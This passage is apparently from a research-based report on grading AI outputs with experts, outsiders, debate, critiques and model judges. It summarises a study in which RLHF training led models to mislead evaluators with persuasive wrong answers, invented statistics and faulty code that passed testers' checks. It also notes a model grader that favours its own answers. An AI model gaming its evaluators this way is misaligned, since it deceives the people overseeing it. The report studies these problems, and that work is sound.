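Even so, the ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient ranked the models in nearly the same order, because individual differences average out over many questions. Hundreds of pairs of graders can show which model writes better business plans, even though one pair is too few to establish whether a single plan is good.

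EuroExec's comparison with humans is less convincing. On 33 questions, the question's author also wrote an answer, and other experts graded it blind. These answers met the passing standard 92.4% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. But the authors had written the grading checklists themselves. They had also revised each question or its checklist until a model met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. An equally experienced executive who hadn't seen the checklist would probably have scored lower.

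### Mistakes and open questions

Two graders can disagree because one has made a mistake or because the field has no settled answer. The dispute over opened ampules in Humanity's Last Exam was mostly the first kind, since a published pharmacy standard covers the point. The question of what the grocery chain should do is the second kind, since no document settles it. In German law, several views of a question are often defensible, and BenGER's rubric gives comparable credit for any view that a solution argues properly.

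One way to tell whether graders disagree because one of them missed an error or because the question is open is to have both write down their reasons and read each other's. A grader who missed an error will usually change the grade once they see it. If both understand the other's reasons and neither changes their grade, the question is probably open. Disagreement alone doesn't show this, since genuine medical uncertainty didn't explain the disagreements among HealthBench's physicians.

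Averaging works well when graders differ in strictness or taste, but badly when errors are hard to spot. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap, and each referee has a 40% chance of noticing it. If three referees vote independently, a majority will reject the proof only 35% of the time, less often than a single referee would. But the chance that at least one of them notices the gap is 78%, and that referee can show it to the others.

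When graders discuss their grades, junior graders may defer to senior ones, or everyone may defer to whoever is most confident. Discussion also makes the final grades useless for measuring agreement, so graders should record their own grades before they talk.

When graders disagree, adjudication lets another person decide, as happened with KernelAudit's human reviewers. It is quick and always produces a grade, but the grade is only as reliable as the adjudicator, who ideally knows more about the item than the first two graders. If the question is open, adjudication hides that by making one person's opinion the official answer. In that case, it would be better to accept either answer, drop the item, or report the range of grades.

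### The cost and supply of experts

Grading one EuroExec question took each grader about five hours, or 50 minutes per response, and the whole set took more than 4,000 hours. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour. OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output, so the 220 public tasks required 1,980 comparisons per model.

A professional's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average. At the median wage for the occupation, that would cost $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, 1,980 hours for each model would cost more than $90,000. The real cost was probably higher, because the comparisons took longer than an hour and, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, people this experienced usually earn more than the median.

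EuroExec paid a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in each contributor's country. That is low for someone who has run a large company's finances, and it may have affected who took part. Arnal and colleagues also expect to lose access to their graders over time, and other graders would produce different scores. With agreement this low, a new group's scores for a new model wouldn't be comparable with the old scores unless the group also regraded some of the old responses.

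Expert evaluation is limited by the number of qualified people as well as by money. GDPval needed at least five qualified people in each occupation, which is manageable for accountants or nurses. A research problem in topology may have only a handful of suitable referees in the world, and some of them will have worked with the person who posed it.

An AI company that hires the graders has an interest in the result. OpenAI recruited the people who compared its own models with its competitors'. The work was unlabeled, but graders could sometimes guess which model had produced it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders showed no sign of favoring OpenAI, since Claude Opus 4.1 came first. A company can influence the result more through its choice of occupations, tasks and experts, and hiding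 the models' names doesn't prevent that.

Graders who work remotely can also have a language model do the reading. The evaluator would then be paying an expert for a model's grades, and agreement between graders might rise, because two people who consult the same model will tend to give the same grade. GDPval's software recorded how long people spent on each comparison. Evaluators can use such a log to catch someone who grades a long report in two minutes, but not someone who asks a model for a verdict and waits an hour to submit it. Using a model is harder to hide when the graders work together in one building, as they do for First Proof.

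## Graders who lack the domain knowledge

Because few experts are available, evaluators want to know how much of the grading a capable outsider could do. The outsider might be a chemist judging a physics answer or a careful layperson judging medical advice. They probably couldn't have produced the answer, but they may be able to tell whether it is right.

### Outsiders on GPQA

David Rein and his co-authors tested outsiders as they built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions and explained the answers. Other specialists in the same field then tried each question and suggested improvements. Finally, people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could search the web freely and averaged more than half an hour per question.

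According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, the specialists scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the outsiders guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they worked out only about 12% of the questions (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34). Their score is low partly because the question writers were trying to stump people who had a search engine, and the set's full title includes the term "Google-proof".

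An outsider who judges a response by working out the answer and comparing is limited by their own ability to answer the question. They would agree with a right answer 34% of the time, which is a false-reject rate of 66%. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree with any given wrong answer 22% of the time, which is the false-accept rate. At these rates, a true 10-point difference between two models would appear as 1.2 points. To do better, the outsider has to learn something from the response itself, such as which step is wrong.

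Models have since overtaken both groups. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. A grader who marked every answer correct would be right 96% of the time but find none of the mistakes. A grader who looks for mistakes can easily be right less often. If a non-expert caught half of the wrong answers and rejected only 5% of the right ones, they would reject about 18 wrong answers and 48 right ones in every 1,000.

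### What outsiders go by

People who can't follow an argument judge it by other signs, such as its fluency, confidence and length, whether it cites sources and whether other sources agree. Language models are fluent whether or not they are right. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) points out that people expect experts to be fluent and often treat fluency as a sign of expertise, because they have few other reliable signs.

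*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that as tasks became denser, human evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. The evaluators, who assessed several models over three rounds, also confused qualities they were supposed to judge separately, such as correctness and relevance.

Citations are a better sign of correctness than fluency is if the grader checks them; otherwise they only make the response look more scholarly. A grader from outside the field can open a cited paper and look for the quoted result, which would have exposed one of the invented theorems in First Proof.

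Collins and colleagues set out to show how misleading a fluent answer can be. Without changing the underlying model, they set up two versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a repository for work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then marked the answers out of 10. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the altered version between 0 and 2. For example, the altered version agreed that the LIGO observatory had detected real waves, but described them as waves in the vacuum instead of in spacetime.

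Collins and colleagues conclude that lay readers could not tell the difference, but they didn't test any lay readers. Their evidence is that the non-physicists on their own team could not have told the difference without help. Readers who looked up the same questions elsewhere might well have noticed, because mainstream sources contradict the altered answers.

Another of their tests shows the limits of looking things up. They asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. A neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, which anyone can find with a search. LIGO also couldn't detect a system with such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low, but an outsider would be unlikely to think of checking that. Only one or two of the models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second.

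### Lay readers and medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested lay readers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. After four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, the researchers chose 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

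The readers judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors volunteer their answers on such forums and may not have been giving their best. Six other physicians rated answers from AI and from doctors without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower, which is a good reason to hide the source from graders.

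The readers rejected 5% of the accurate AI answers and accepted 87% of the inaccurate ones. With these graders, a model that was always accurate would score 95%, and one that was always inaccurate would score 87%. Some of the inaccurate answers were only doubtful, because an answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" accurate or worse. The readers might have noticed clearer errors more often.

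One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is to drain it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A layperson could easily mistake that caution for good judgment.

### Answers trained to win approval

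GPT-3's errors were accidental, but training can also favor errors that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give responses that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. Several studies had found that evaluators more readily approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit such weaknesses.

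In the first of two tasks, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. The table shows the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted.

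| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings from a program trained for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, ratings from a general-purpose program | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Training barely changed how often the model was right. In the first row's experiment, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of choices between two answers, which is worse than chance.

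The evaluators took at least as much care after the model was trained. Those checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted an answer because of its made-up statistics.

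Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the program that rated the answers was never given the passages. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly and could earn a better rating only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues corrected this in one of the two reading experiments and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer found ratings rising without accuracy, which was the sign of gaming they were looking for.

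They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The original study is poor evidence about what ordinary training does to a model, but its measurements of people are still useful. Evaluators with a few minutes per response accepted 30% to 47% of wrong responses before the training, and a higher share after it had made the responses more persuasive.

### More time and a search engine

Outsiders might do much better with more than three minutes and access to other sources. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and argument first, and knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was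 right on 75% of the questions.

After their research, the participants were right on 73% to 74% of the questions, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. This checking cost at least $17.50 per question.

Doing this research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong argument usually contains many true statements, and a person who looks them up finds support for each one. The pattern persisted in a second group, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

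A separate group of ten people worked without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the AI's answer helps, but the wide range of scores suggests that evaluators should test outsiders individually before relying on them.

An earlier study had more encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model beat both the model and unaided people on general-knowledge questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works only while people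 know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

### Written critiques

A critique is a list of specific flaws in a response, usually written by another model. The grader confirms or dismisses each objection, which should be easier than finding the flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people evaluating summaries found about 50% more flaws when they saw a model's critiques. Summaries suit this method because anyone can compare an objection with the original text.

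A grader from outside a specialized field may be no more able to judge a critique of a response than the response itself. GPT-4 explained why each of 648 programs did or didn't work. Every explanation reached the right verdict, but expert programmers found problems in 323 of them. An expert could still use a faulty explanation as a hint about where to look, but an outsider might reject a sound program because of an objection that only sounds technical.

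The critic can also miss the flaw. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems they could solve themselves.

Half of the freelancers in the web-research experiment received a milder kind of critique, a list of questions to investigate about GPT-4's answer. The list didn't help, as those who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful, so the list may have taken time from better ideas.

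To measure whether a critique finds the real flaw, researchers need solutions whose flaws are already known. *FindTheFlaws* provides five sets of them:

| Set | Size | Source of the flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science, finance) | 95 questions | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and a person checked it |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 questions | GPT-4's own answers, mostly wrong according to the key |
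| CELS (law, surgery, Lojban) | 452 arguments | Models argued for both answers, and experts reviewed every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions | Experts accepted or rewrote misleading solutions drafted by GPT-4 |
| Python650 | 648 programs | GPT-4 inserted bugs into about half of them |

Judges have to say whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the error. Identifying the error matters because a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, and the same reasoning would lead them to reject good solutions. Recchia and colleagues used the sets to test models, but the sets would also suit human judges from outside the field.

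### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, the model arguing for the right answer should usually win, even if the judge knows less than either model.

In studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), human judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Most of the questions were about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. These questions favor debate because a quotation from the story can settle a dispute without specialist knowledge.

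The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real models are right more often, so a judge can do well just by agreeing with them. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than with one modern model arguing for its own answer.

Researchers tested a short form of debate with 192 people, who each answered four questions. Everyone could question a model that was known to answer three of their four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone.

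The overall benefit was not statistically significant, but reading both arguments clearly helped when the model was wrong, which was on a quarter of the questions. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, it amounted to about 16 points there. That is useful to an evaluator who mainly wants to catch errors, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

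Debaters who argue for the truth may have less of an advantage on harder questions. A model can be right because it has recognized a pattern it can't put into words, while a wrong answer has a simple argument in its favor. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of predicting the next word in a technical document. The most likely word may depend on many small clues, and a debater could find it easier to defend a less likely one.

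### Smaller steps

Dividing a solution into numbered steps lets a grader consider one claim at a time. The best evidence that people can grade this way comes from mathematics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to competition problems. The model they trained with feedback on steps solved 78% of the test problems, substantially more than one trained with feedback only on final answers. The human judgments must therefore have been accurate enough to be useful, but the experiment tested the model, not how well non-experts can grade.

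Graders without domain knowledge can't be expected to settle a point on which experts disagree. Mathematical steps are usually either right or wrong, but a sentence about surgery may be true and still misleading. At least two experts reviewed each of the 4,843 sentences in CELS, one of the FindTheFlaws datasets, and for 18% of the sentences, exactly one reviewer saw a serious problem.

Small error rates also add up over the steps of a long proof. If one objection is enough to reject a solution, an outsider who wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps has a 64% chance of rejecting a correct 20-step solution. Farrow and colleagues' claim-by-claim check of medical responses had the same weakness.

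Changing how the solution is written may also help. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model to write solutions and a weaker one to check them. The first model's solutions became easier to check but slightly less accurate. The problems were grade-school mathematics, which an outsider needs little help to check.

### Independent answers

Comparing independent answers requires the least knowledge from the grader. Several people or models answer the same question without seeing each other's work, and the grader checks whether they agree. As with answer keys, agreement means much more when the answer is hard to guess.

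Recchia and colleagues used a version of this method to check the answer key for their medical set. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 questions, with a median time of 29 minutes. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. They couldn't tell whether the key was wrong, the clinicians were wrong, or British and American practice differed.

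The clinicians could see GPT-4's responses as they answered, so their answers were not independent of GPT-4's. According to the key, GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of the questions, yet the main clinician agreed with it on 69% of the first 149. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians how badly GPT-4 did on this set. On the remaining 170 questions, the main clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The warning made no significant difference to the other clinicians, who had agreed with GPT-4 less often before it.

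Independent solvers can also make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbook or trained on the same data. Their agreement is then evidence of what most sources claim. An outsider who relied on it would reach the right answer for the fine-structure constant, but would be misled on a question where a common belief is wrong.

### When checking is easier than solving

These aids don't give outsiders an expert's knowledge, so they work best when checking an answer takes much less knowledge than finding it. One question in the web-research experiment asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Writing either sentence takes a good command of Lojban, but an outsider can choose between them in a few minutes with a dictionary, which shows that *klaku* refers to crying and *krixa*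 to screaming.

Other Lojban questions in *FindTheFlaws* are much harder to check. They ask which of two sentences is grammatical, and one expert objected to 18 of the 48, saying that neither sentence was grammatical. The other expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the kind of rule involved. A dictionary doesn't help with this dispute, and an outsider might not even discover it.

Checking is also difficult when each step looks right but the method is wrong. The experts who worked on the flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus were asked for errors that would fool a non-expert with web access and a calculator. Suppose a solution uses the formula ½*mv*² to calculate the kinetic energy of an electron moving at 90% of the speed of light. A non-expert can find that formula in any physics textbook and confirm that the arithmetic is correct. A physics student would reject the solution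 immediately, because the formula holds only at speeds far below that of light. Here it gives less than a third of the true energy.

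## Language models as graders

Current language models contain some of the knowledge that an outside grader lacks, such as the fact that ½*mv*² fails near the speed of light. They are also cheap enough to grade a whole evaluation set. But their accuracy depends heavily on whether the evaluator gives them the right answer to each question.

### The grading procedure

The evaluator gives the model grader a prompt that contains the question, the response, the grading instructions and sometimes the correct answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The grader is given both accepted dates, so it only has to recognize them in the response. It returns "complete" if the response gives both, "partial" if it gives one, and "failed" if it gives neither or adds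 a wrong one.

Other prompts include a reference solution or a marking scheme. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of research problems in theoretical computer science, gives the grader a human proof of each statement. The grader must decide whether the model's proof is also correct, even if it takes a different approach.

A grader given only a problem and a proof has to work out for itself whether the proof is correct. In a sample prompt of this kind from *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the grader must return a whole-number score from 0 to 7, a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors, in a fixed format that a program can read.

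Evaluators often run the grader several times and combine the verdicts. *TCS-BENCH* calls Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, four times and accepts a proof if at least three verdicts are favorable. If each call accepted 90% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones, and the calls made independent mistakes, this rule would accept 95% of correct proofs and 8% of incorrect ones.

Repeated calls to one model tend to repeat its mistakes. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had models grade each proof 16 times. Taking the most common grade improved agreement with experts by only about 5% over a single grading. The voting rule also affects which errors remain. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepted proofs were more likely to be correct when the vote had to be unanimous, while a majority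 vote accepted more of the correct proofs.

### With and without the answer key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much the answer key matters. They used 755 questions about perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. A program could compute the answers, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way, from 45,441 records of experimental cells. Six systems, all running the small model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

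Three models graded every answer under three conditions: with the answer key and the permitted tolerance, with the material the system had retrieved (up to eight passages and any database queries), and with only the question and answer.

| Grader | Information | Agreement with the key | Kappa | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 99.4% | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
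| | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Neither | 84.9% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 88.4% | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Neither | 55.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 85.0% | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Neither | 49.2% | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

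Without the key, Claude's grades agreed with it 84.9% of the time, only 5.3 points more than those of a grader that rejected every answer, since 79.6% of the answers were wrong. Both Qwen models fell below that baseline when they graded without the key.

The retrieved material barely helped Claude, since eight passages are too few to check a median over hundreds of papers. Questions about a single paper were also difficult, and Claude still accepted 30% of the wrong answers to them when it had the passages. A paper usually reports several cells, including controls, so a wrong answer can be a real measurement from a different cell.

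A bad grader can also get the overall accuracy right if its errors cancel out. With the retrieved material, Claude's grades put the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly right, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers. A bad grader can be consistent, too. When Claude regraded 300 answers without the key, it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time.

With the answer key, Claude ranked the six systems in the correct order. Without it, Claude still ordered 13 of the 15 pairs correctly but overrated the best system, which could query the database. It accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Qwen3-14B made a much worse mistake, ranking first the system that had no access to papers or data and whose true accuracy was 4.2%.

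A few answers in the key may be wrong. Han and colleagues found that six depended on suspiciously high efficiency records, at least half of which came from papers on cells for indoor light. Removing those questions hardly changed the results.

### What agreement between graders means

Evaluators who can't afford experts often compare two model graders with each other. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how easily 38 models were distracted by giving them 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. A program marked the simplest answers, and Grok 4.3 graded the rest using the verified answer and a worked solution. For responses with an explanation, Grok 4.3 also marked whether the reasoning was correct and whether the final answer followed from it.

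Gemini 3.1 Pro then regraded a sample with the same information. It agreed with Grok on 97.6% of the 2,634 responses whose final answers both models judged (kappa 0.95). Of the 62 disagreements, 56 were answers that Gemini accepted and Grok rejected. Random errors would have split about evenly, so Gemini was consistently more lenient, but this changed the average score by only about two points. The estimated harm from the irrelevant passage, which Akimitsu wanted to check, was the same with either grader.

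When two graders give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates here add up to at least 2.4%. But the agreement figure sets no upper limit on those error rates, because both graders would probably follow a mistake in the answer key.

Suppose two graders are each wrong on 10% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree 100% of the time and are still wrong on 10%. Two copies of one model would therefore score higher on agreement than two different models with the same accuracy.

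Low agreement between graders is more informative than high agreement, because it shows that at least one grader is unreliable. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had pairs of open-weight models audit the same step-by-step solutions. They found almost no agreement beyond what chance would produce.

### Model graders and professionals

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders with 149 American physicians. In June 2026, the physicians read pairs of unlabeled answers to questions that doctors in their own specialty had asked. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool. The physicians said which answer was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and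 completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

The model graders usually agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the comparison of pairs used in EuroExec, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs in all. If there were no ties, the average taus correspond to these counts:

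| Grader | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Several models combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 did worst because it favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked those answers last on every quality. Hiding the labels didn't prevent this. A model may rate text higher when it resembles its own, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the model.

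Tau probably makes the graders look somewhat worse than they were. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, but tau penalizes a grader as much for swapping those two as for swapping two systems with very different ratings. The physicians' judgments were also noisy, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and only 0.09 on verifiability. OpenEvidence ran the survey and supplied the questions, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. These facts cast more doubt on OpenEvidence's first place than on GPT-5.5's preference for itself.

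An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 as a grader with both experts and laypeople. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between two models' answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 chose between the same answers.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
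| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with laypeople | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a patient. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sided with laypeople because companies mostly train models on laypeople's preferences. Telling it to act as an expert produced only a small gain in each field, which may have come from a single question out of 25, since all of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of four. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but later models can still learn the same preferences if laypeople rate their training responses.

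### Grading proofs

Two studies from 2026 make it possible to separate the two kinds of error in grading mathematical proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model graders with human experts on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at the advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also tested graders on AI-written proofs that experts had annotated.

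| Grader | Source | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | *QEDBENCH* | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | *QEDBENCH* | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | *QEDBENCH* | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | *AdvancedMathBench* | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *AdvancedMathBench* | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *AdvancedMathBench* | 62.1% | 3.6% |

The two approximate figures come from the formula for observed scores. Human experts passed 67.7% of the *QEDBENCH* proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and had a false-accept rate of 38.0%, so its false-reject rate must have been about 9%.

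At those error rates, a model that correctly proved 10% of a set's theorems would score about 43%, and almost four fifths of the proofs the grader accepted would be wrong. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may grade better, but they also write better proofs, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

A grader can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 rejected 65.0% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, but only 50.8% of the invalid proofs were rejected with an explanation that matched the experts'. Another model judged whether the explanations matched, so the second figure is less certain.

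A grader's error rate in one field may not hold in another. Gonzalez and colleagues found that several graders were too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where they penalized proofs for not spelling out standard steps that experts accept. The study covered ten fields, but not topology. Switching GPT-5.2 Pro to a stricter rubric hardly changed how closely its scores followed the experts'.

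Language models grade better with a reference solution, but still not as well as an expert. Ospanov and colleagues tested them on 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which two experts had graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. In the main test, the models' agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70 when they had the reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Even with both, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were about 1.4 points too high on average.

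A reference solution can also lead a grader to reject valid alternatives. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model that had the instructor's solution sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach or for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

Some results are more encouraging. In graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.48 to 0.51 between a model grader and three experts, not far below the 0.57 between two of the experts. The grader, however, seemed to miss subtle mistakes in definitions. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that the *TCS-BENCH* grader agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs after its developers refined the prompt.

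*TCSAlgBench* uses three GPT-5.5 graders that see no reference proof, so that result doesn't apply to them. One of its authors read ten proofs the graders had accepted and found all ten correct. A sample that small is compatible with up to 31% of accepted proofs being wrong, and the check didn't measure how many correct proofs the graders rejected.

Language models may grade research-level proofs better when they check one step at a time. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent that did this caught all ten invalid proofs in a small test and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. It stopped on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. Simpler graders repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones.

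More careful checking can replace false accepts with false rejects. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut false accepts on written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false rejects rose and overall agreement with the human graders did not improve. On proofs that used computer code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

### Weaker graders and shared errors

*TCS-BENCH* uses Gemini 3.1 Flash to grade much stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Pro. This can work if the grader mostly has to compare an answer with the reference proof. Similarly, in Lin's experiment with official exam answers, cheap models gave nearly the same marks as strong ones. But if a strong model finds an unfamiliar proof, the reference is less useful and the weak grader has to follow the argument by itself. It may reject a correct proof because it can't follow it, or accept a flawed one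 because it can't find the gap.

Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues as evidence that model graders fail on problems they couldn't solve themselves. An evaluator testing the strongest model can't fix this by choosing a stronger grader, and must use a weaker model, a similar one or the model itself.

A model that gets a theorem wrong while writing a proof will probably make the same error while grading it. Akimitsu asked every question five times and found that models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer when the prompt included an irrelevant passage. If such a model graded its own answer by solving the problem again, it would often reach the same wrong answer and mark it correct.

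In the perovskite study, one of the graders, Qwen3-14B, had also written the answers. Without the answer key, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers it had written without sources. But the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same answers, so errors shared by the grader and the answering model may matter less here than the graders' general weakness.

After adjusting for the quality of the proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for graders to favor models from their own family. This doesn't rule out errors shared between graders and the models they grade, because a mistake that every company's model makes would not show up as favoritism.

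### Checking a model grader

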